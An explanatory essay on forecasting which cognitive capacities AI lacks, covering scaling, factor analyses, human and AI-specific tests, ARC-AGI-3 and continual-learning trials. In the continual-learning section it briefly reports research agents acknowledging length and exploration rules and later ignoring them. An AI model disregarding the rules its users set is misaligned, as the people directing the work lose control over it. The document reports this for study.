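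The 230 models came from many developers and differed in more than size, so this was a looser comparison than a true scaling experiment. Many models of this type attach a ready-made image encoder, the part that processes the picture, to a language model. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, an early example, had the same encoder. If most of the extra parameters went into the language model, the flat line for object boundaries may show only that developers had not enlarged the encoder. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are too old to show what current systems lack. The results are still useful as evidence that scale can improve one ability on a list far more than another.

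### Why scale is hard to credit for recent gains

Size and computation are easy to confuse, even when developers publish the details. The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one number. The research group Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Meta's model | Release | Parameters | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
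| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 7 billion | 96 |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 13 billion | 100 |
| LLaMA-33B | February 2023 | 33 billion | 107 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 110 |
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 116 |

The first four models belong to one family, and their scores rise steadily with size. The fifth, Llama 3-8B, is about as small as the first, LLaMA-7B, but scores 20 points more. Meta trained LLaMA-7B on about 1 trillion tokens and Llama 3-8B on about 15 trillion, so the later model took roughly 17 times as much computation. At the rate of improvement within the 2023 family, that much more computation would add about 15 points. Most of the gain could therefore come from scale, counting data as well as model size, rather than from better methods. The margins of error are wide, at about 9 points either way for LLaMA-7B.

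Nobody outside the companies can do even this much for the leading models, but what the companies have released suggests that scale has not been the main cause of recent gains. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same computation. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

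Reinforcement learning is the clearest example, because it comes after pretraining and leaves the pretraining loss unchanged. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137.

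Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion from a longer period. OpenAI's published figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the ECI score rose from 126 to 153. He therefore attributes OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 almost entirely to later training and the shift to reasoning models. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code and changed how its models split text into tokens during that period. But even a large error in the loss would not account for most of the 27-point gain.

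Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques developers add mostly harness intelligence that a model gains in pretraining, by learning to predict well. If so, the last thing a developer changed before a gap closed may not be the main reason it closed. Reinforcement learning, for example, might have achieved little with a weaker base model. A forecaster who records "added method" for a gap would be right about what changed but could still underestimate how much it depended on earlier scale. Reinforcement learning is also partly a matter of scale, because developers can spend more computation on it.

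Progress in pretraining sped up again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital notes that measured capabilities did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

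Either scale or method could have made loss fall faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. If so, the chart shows the combined effect of scale and method, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

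Estimates of the overall rate of algorithmic progress also vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025, and cites an earlier estimate of about three times for pretraining alone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the high figures depend on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model looks efficient by comparison. This is a good objection if the aim is to measure progress among the most efficient models, but it does not affect the post's narrower claim about how quickly others catch up.

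It is also unclear whether carefully filtered text counts as more of the same or as a new method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of newer designs may have been to make very large training runs possible.

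A deeper problem is that the value of a method can depend on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, grows as models get bigger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A new design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A developer who adopts the design before scaling up would credit it with a 10% improvement in efficiency, while one who scales up first would credit it with a fourfold improvement. Both developers end up with the same model, and neither account of what scale contributed is more correct.

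The timing of the speed-ups gives some indirect evidence about their cause. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that the 2024 acceleration was confined to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. Each company might have sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with the research. Under either explanation, the cause was something other than bigger pretraining runs.

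The strongest evidence that scale by itself closes gaps still comes from older model families such as GPT-3. According to figures from Burnell, Hao and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model had 65 times as many parameters as one of the smaller ones, but both learned from the same amount of text.

### Whether AI abilities divide as human ones do

Anyone who lists capacities also assumes that they can improve separately. Psychologists use factor analysis to study this in people, and researchers have applied it to AI by treating each model as a test-taker.

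Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. Scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. They compared each factor with model size and with whether developers had trained the models to follow instructions.

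| Factor | Correlation with size | Correlation with instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Model size (on a logarithmic scale) accounts for 49% of the variation in comprehension and about a quarter of the variation in each of the other abilities, based on the squared correlations. The margins of error overlap, so these figures don't prove that comprehension benefits most. Models with instruction training tended to be better at reasoning and worse at plain prediction, so a single change may help one ability and harm another.

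The factors did not match the psychologists' labels exactly. Two tests of deductive reasoning were only weakly linked to the reasoning factor, and a test of common sense was grouped with comprehension. The researchers acknowledged that the statistical fit was poor, but they repeated the analysis with a method better suited to small samples. At least 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Models from one company tend to share data and methods, so the sample was effectively smaller than 29.

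Most other analyses have found a single dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac used 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation, plus a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component explained 75% of the variation across eight tests in Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor also explained 75% across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks.

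Model size, measured by the number of parameters, explained only 25% of the differences between models on the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Training data, methods and release date presumably account for much of the rest.

The ECI assumes a single dimension from the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, give each model one capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

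score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This lets researchers compare models that never took the same tests, which is useful because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. But the ECI can't reveal a missing capacity, because it gives each model a single number. If a model does very well at mathematics and badly at vision, the calculation finds the number that best fits both results. The highest score in November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

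### What a general factor means for a checklist

If one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores on each test, and nothing else links the tests, any two of them correlate at 0.75. A list of ten gaps on such tests then contains far fewer than ten independent pieces of information, and the gaps should tend to close at around the same time.

This makes a large difference to a forecast that combines several gaps. In the earlier example of seven gaps with an 80% chance each, the chance that all of them close by 2030 was 21% if they were independent. If the uncertainties follow bell curves and correlate at 0.75, it is about 57%. But that calculation uses a correlation between models' scores as the correlation between the dates on which gaps close, and nobody has shown that the two are the same. It is useful for seeing how much the forecast depends on independence, but the 57% is not a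 reliable estimate.

A general factor also can't include a capacity that every model lacks, just as human factor analysis misses what every adult can do. One example is long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Factor analysis therefore reveals least about the capacities that matter most to a list of what AI lacks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% result partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, because so many measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic and distinct abilities.

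The core knowledge results support that criticism. Li and colleagues found no correlation between basic and advanced abilities in models that take in images, which is hard to reconcile with a single factor underlying all abilities. The difference probably comes from the tests. Developers compete on the well-known benchmarks and try to raise all of those scores with each release, but few were trying to improve performance on tasks with shuffled cups.

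A general factor in models need not have the same cause as the one in people. Suppose a researcher tests children aged 4 to 16 and finds that vocabulary, running speed and shoe size rise together. Factor analysis would produce a strong general factor, but it would mostly reflect age. Among adults, shoe size is almost unrelated to vocabulary. A sample of models released over several years has the same problem, because newer models usually have more computation, better data and better training. Researchers who study human intelligence avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. AI researchers could instead compare models with similar release dates and training budgets. If the general factor shrank a great deal, forecasters would have less reason to expect the remaining gaps to close at the same time.

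## Human cognitive tests given to AI systems

The factor analyses compared models with one another, but a forecaster who wants to mark a capacity as missing has to compare models with people. One way to do this is to give both the same test. Psychologists have many tests, and the best come with norms, which show how a score compares with those of a large sample of people. However, it is hard to know what a score means when a machine takes the test.

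### From ten abilities to one score

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their ten abilities 10 points and divided the points among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2 points each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, so auditory processing, which includes keeping a musical beat, counts as much as mathematics.

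| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

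Reasoning, vision and hearing supplied 17 of GPT-5's 30 extra points. Retrieval and speed improved no more than storage did.

The scheme describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a model by hand and add the best benchmarks available at the time. As a result, the scheme goes out of date more slowly than a benchmark, but two assessors could easily reach different totals for the same model.

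Models released after GPT-5 have no official score. In August 2026 the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still relied on the published figures. The 57% therefore describes a model that OpenAI has replaced several times. Some of the progress since then wouldn't raise the score anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

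### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

The 57% is an arithmetic mean, with the ten scores adding up to 57 out of a possible 100. Every point counts equally, so full marks in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory storage. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a system could look general while failing completely at something essential.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

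(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, however high the others are. Above zero, equal percentage gains count equally, so doubling a score of 2 helps as much as doubling a score of 5. The mean is extremely sensitive to changes near zero. If an assessor gave GPT-5 a tenth of a point for storage, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 39%, while its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 57.1%.

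Both are special cases of the generalized mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weaknesses even more. As p approaches −∞, M(p) approaches the lowest score, and in that limit strengths no longer offset a weakness. Fourati avoids choosing one exponent by averaging M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This coherence-based measure is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, with the GPT-5 figure based on a version of its profile that totals 58% instead of 57%.

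Fourati's table lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16% rather than zero because the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The 16% is not a meaningful measurement, since a replacement a million times smaller would have produced about 4%. The coherence-based score is less sensitive to zeros, and would still be about 22% with an exact zero for storage.

Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that a weak part can limit the whole. The 24% is also closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard they are. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the leaderboard from ARC Prize, the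 foundation behind the puzzles, but that does not mean its abilities were 95.8% of the way to a balanced human profile.

How far strengths can offset weaknesses depends on the work. A zero for storage doesn't matter when translating a letter, which doesn't require lasting memory, but it might make running a year-long project impossible. No single exponent suits both cases, and the choice can change a forecast by years. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart. A straight line through their arithmetic means reaches 100% in early 2029, while a line through their coherence-based scores reaches it in 2036. Two points are far too few for a real forecast, but the seven-year difference comes entirely from the method of averaging.

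### DeepMind's protocol and its competition

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed assessing each cognitive faculty separately. They would first test an AI system on many tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and finally plot where the system falls in the human range on each faculty.

They set conditions for the first two stages. Some tasks should isolate a single faculty, and the full set should vary in difficulty and format. Testers should keep the questions private, and outsiders should check the tasks and the results. The human sample should represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, and participants should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI.

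The result is a percentile for each faculty, the share of people the system outperforms. A system below the median on any faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, and would have a better all-round profile than most people. If people's scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten.

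In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published profiles of hypothetical systems, because good tests for much of the list didn't exist. They ran a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes, to fill the five largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The winners designed tests but did not produce a complete profile of any model. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints that AI had obviously written another winning entry. The article is an opinion piece that promotes no-code software, and the complaints came from an online forum, so neither shows that the entry was a bad test.

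zxsimon, a winner in the executive functions track, describes two sets of simple games in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. A version of Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then decided it had to finish what it had started.

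In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which others. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, found a winning match on its third turn but kept testing alternatives until about turn 13, when the rules reversed. All five people who tried the games found them trivial. These five acquaintances are far from the representative sample that the protocol calls for, but their experience shows that the games aren't hard for everyone.

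zxsimon also considered measuring metacognition through bets, because a model's statement that it is 80% sure may have no connection with what it does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining to answer scores 0. A model with a probability p of being right gains on average by answering only if

p − 4(1 − p) > 0

which means p > 0.8. A model that says it is 60% sure and answers anyway is either misreporting its confidence or failing to act on it. The test assumes that the model is trying to maximise its points, and this is hard to check.

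### An intelligence test and its norms

The protocol calls for collecting new human data, but established intelligence tests already have norms. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave language models parts of the WAIS-IV, the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024). Most models reached at least the 99.5th percentile for working memory, which involved holding and rearranging strings of letters and numbers. Most also reached at least the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension. Models that accept images scored between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles for perceptual reasoning.

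These results are now dated, but the working memory score still shows how much the choice of test matters. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5 only 4 out of 10 for working memory, because they also tested memory for sounds, images and long videos. A forecaster using the Wechsler norms would have crossed working memory off the list of what AI lacks in 2024, even though it would still have been on a list based on the later scheme in late 2025.

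People find strings of digits difficult because they have to keep the digits in mind after hearing them. A language model that receives the digits as text still has them in its input when it answers, so the test puts little demand on the working memory it was designed to measure. The model's score does rank at the 99.5th percentile of human scores, but that doesn't mean the model has the working memory of a person at that level.

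### Intuitive physics and spatial memory

IntPhys 2's method comes from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. Its videos test models on four principles: objects keep existing when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. People scored almost perfectly on the videos where 2025 models scored near chance.

MindCube, another 2025 benchmark, tests spatial memory. The model sees a scene from a few viewpoints and must answer questions about parts that aren't visible from its assumed position. Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, found that existing models did little better than guessing. In the same study, training a model to draw a map of the scene and then reason from it raised accuracy from 37.8% to 60.8%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 70.7%.

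Neither set of results reliably shows what models lacked in late 2026. A newer test shows how quickly such scores can go out of date.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, make a plan, and apply what they learn in one level to the next. The designers avoided cultural knowledge so that players would have to rely on reasoning. About 500 members of the public took part in testing, and at least two people solved each game. The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

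R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's way of managing context | 99.9% |
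| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The spring failures were informative because testers could replay every move. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common kinds. In the first, models worked out what an action did but not what it was for. In a game about dipping a bucket into paint, Opus 4.7 learned how to turn the bucket and how to dip it but never combined the two. In the second, models mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout. In the third, models sometimes completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished one first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character, and that assumption left it stuck on the second level.

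In July, OpenAI found that part of the problem was the test's set-up. The standard set-up discarded a model's earlier reasoning and kept only the notes it wrote. When OpenAI turned on two ordinary settings, one that retained the reasoning and one that compressed long conversations, GPT-5.6's score tripled. No leading model had got past the first level of the paint game in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings.

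The September results separate the two influences better. In the standard set-up, changing the model from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 7.78% to 62.7%. Letting Astra keep its earlier reasoning, as OpenAI's set-up does, raised it to 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, which ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up and from 96.7% to 99.9% in OpenAI's. Keeping earlier reasoning therefore improved the score more than increasing the reasoning effort did.

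Testers disagree about which result to use. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models. It now reports both scores, however. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark. The higher score seems more useful to a forecaster interested in what AI can do at work, because customers can also use the settings behind it.

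Software around a model can have an even larger effect. NVIDIA (2026) reported that the agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. But AVO was scored on the public games, which anyone can study, while the leaderboard uses games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. The winning systems were open source and could run offline, so strong results no longer required access to a leading company's model.

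Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even on games it could solve. With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

Every model scored below 1% on this test in March, but models had closed the gap in exploration on it within eight months. A forecaster who marked exploration as missing in March would have been right according to the scores, but could reasonably have estimated that closing the gap would take several years. A score near zero shows that a system cannot do the task under the test's conditions, but it gives almost no information about how soon systems will succeed.

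### How a test can mislead

Low construct validity can make an AI system look better or worse than it is.

The most familiar reason a model scores too high is that its training data contained the answers. A model that has memorised the answers to 40% of the questions and can solve half of the rest will score 70%, but it would score 50% on new questions. Intelligence tests are especially vulnerable if their questions have circulated for years. Burnell and colleagues want private questions for this reason, and they don't think existing benchmarks are sufficient, partly because many are public.

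A system can also succeed on new questions by a method that people don't use, and that success can still be a good guide to later performance. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra invented a compact algebraic notation to track objects and plan its moves, and the notation worked on level after level. Opus 4.7 also used an unusual method, a mistaken theory about teleporting, which produced a correct result once and then failed. Testers can distinguish the two cases by changing the task and checking whether the system still succeeds.

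Scores can be too low when a test demands something besides the capacity it is meant to measure, as the image version of Raven's matrices did. ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up also lowered scores by discarding the models' earlier reasoning. The perceptual reasoning scores on the WAIS-IV may be too low as well, since a model that misreads a picture can't show how well it reasons about it. Testing each faculty in several formats, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, would help identify these cases.

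Even when a test is fair, it can be unclear what human norms mean for an AI system's score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that standardising a test on people makes the procedure repeatable but doesn't show that the test measures the same property in a machine. A test that does so has what psychologists call measurement invariance. In people, vocabulary and reasoning tend to go together, so an employer can infer something about an applicant's reasoning from a high vocabulary score. But a language model can have a very large vocabulary and reason badly, as several did in 2023.

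### Tests designed for AI

These problems are a reason to build tests around the ways AI fails. The designers of human tests had no reason to check for mistakes that people rarely make. Burnell and colleagues also expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that humans lack, which no human test would cover.

An inventory drawn from a psychology textbook would probably omit reliability on easy questions. A psychologist normally asks a person each question once, because the person would remember it the second time. But an AI model can give different answers each time it starts afresh. If it has a 98% chance of answering an easy question correctly, its chance of being right 20 times in a row is only about 67%. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of everyday questions. It has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle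 hackathon*) and tests whether models answer correctly every time rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

Defenders of human tests can reply that a forecast of human-level AI needs a human standard. If a model fails 5% of the questions on an AI-specific test, we can't tell whether that is a gap without knowing how often people fail them. New tests also lack the decades of evidence that, as zxsimon notes, link human test results to professional success.

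This is a good reason to collect human data but not a reason to prefer old tests, because researchers can design tasks around AI's weaknesses and then give them to people, as ARC Prize did. Both kinds of test lack evidence about how AI systems perform later, since the record that makes a Wechsler score useful covers only people. Burnell and colleagues accept that cognitive tests cannot replace trials of a whole system on the work it will do. They expect the tests to help explain why a system fails and the trials to be better for predicting its economic effects.

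## What AI systems in use achieve despite missing capacities

Anyone who forecasts from a list of gaps assumes that each gap limits what AI can do. Trials of whole systems can test that assumption. Continual learning is a good capacity to start with, because the researchers who assessed AI between 2024 and early 2026 broadly agreed that AI lacked it.

### What continual learning would add

The essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes continual learning from memory. A system with memory can store an experience and look it up later, while a system that learns continually also gets better at its work because of the experience. Suppose a new bookkeeper discovers that one supplier's invoices count the tax twice. Remembering this keeps her from making the same mistake with that supplier, but if she also learns from it, she becomes quicker to spot odd invoices from anyone, even if she can't say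 exactly what she looks for.

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so anything it learns while working has to be supplied again in its input. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this is a decisive weakness. He had tried using models for tasks such as rewriting transcripts, and found their work passable but could not coach them to improve. He compared this to teaching the saxophone when each student gets only one attempt and the teacher can only write better instructions for the next beginner. In his view, people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their own failures.

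Others think current models are already intelligent enough and only need the right scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, from early 2026, calls this a common response and rejects it. He thought some of the gaps were in raw skill, and that building the scaffolding was a big part of the challenge anyway. At the time, he considered AI worse than almost anyone at managing work that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

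### How well the workarounds work

Developers compensate for the gap mainly with long context windows, saved notes and retrieval. A long context window keeps recent work available to the model, and when it fills up, the software replaces older material with a summary (compaction). An agent can also write notes to a file and reread them in its next session. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input.

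All of these work best for knowledge that somebody can write down. Patel thought summaries would work well for programmers, because their work is already text, but would be fragile elsewhere. Repeated summarising also loses information. If an instruction has a 95% chance of being kept in each summary, the chance that it remains after 20 summaries is about 36%.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, saw agents stop following instructions in this way. They gave agents six days to write a research paper and set rules for its length and for how long to explore ideas. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them, and both papers ran over the nine-page limit. The researchers blamed poor management of the context window. That may not fully explain it, because in a rerun with another model, the draft still had badly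 formatted figures even though the software supplied the instructions on every turn.

In a cleaner test, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play the first part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. In July, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear improvement and stayed far below the 20 out of 21 points that one experienced player had recently scored.

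Much of the difficulty came from fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got about eight, and practice didn't help. They also experimented little with their decks, although the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst.

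Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing an experienced player's advice. They gained only 2 to 3.5 points, although a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. This suggests that better notes alone are not enough, because the models had trouble both writing good advice and using it.

By late 2026, the main result was out of date. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, so a forecaster who listed learning from practice as missing in July would have had to revise the entry within about five months. The models' parameters presumably stayed fixed, since Epoch AI was testing released products. If so, the models learned by making better use of notes and context, which supports the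 view that workarounds can achieve a lot. Still, ten rounds of one game is much less practice than a year in a job.

Some systems do change their parameters while they work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026 that keeps training a model on the problem in front of it. It produced a low-level program for graphics chips that ran over 15% better than the best human versions. But the method aims to find one good solution and does not build skill from one problem to the next.

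### Proofs by systems with known gaps

None of this stopped AI from settling famous problems in the autumn of 2026. VP ≠ VNP, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities that can be computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc

A shortcut computes the determinant of a large table in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the table's width. The statement VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

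OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The proof has a consequence for the problem of dividing a network's members into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known method always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. The proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that the proof uses a completely new construction.

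The mathematician who commented on the Second Thoughts essay had said that a person who proved a conjecture of this kind would have to show five of the six capacities the essay listed as missing. Either AI had acquired more of those capacities than testers realised, or it found the proofs by a different method. Either way, the list was a poor guide to what AI could prove.

But mathematics suits AI unusually well. The problems are short and public, most of the relevant knowledge is in writing, and a program such as Lean can check the answer, which it can't do for a plan to decorate a bathroom. The companies may also have used internal models with fewer gaps than the public ones that outsiders assess, as Anthropic did for the invariant subspace problem. The proofs show that AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work without human-like learning on the job, but they are much weaker evidence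 about work that depends on months of experience with particular people and places.

### Good test scores and failed projects

Claude Fable 5's results vary widely between tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that it scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, where an earlier Claude model had scored below 10% at the start of the year. But when Epoch AI tested whether models could match a recent human invention in AI training, Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

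In that experiment, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to beat a strong existing method. The human invention used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The researchers lowered this to 15% after correcting for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluding gains that came from repeated runs.

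The models were short of ideas, but they also had trouble implementing the human method. GPT-6 Astra, which seemed to remember the method from its training data, rebuilt part of it and got the highest score of the models, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on whole research projects in a six-day trial. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data has changed. For each question, Claude had $3,000 of model use, rented graphics chips and full internet access. The original authors graded the resulting papers on a six-point scale, as they would for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

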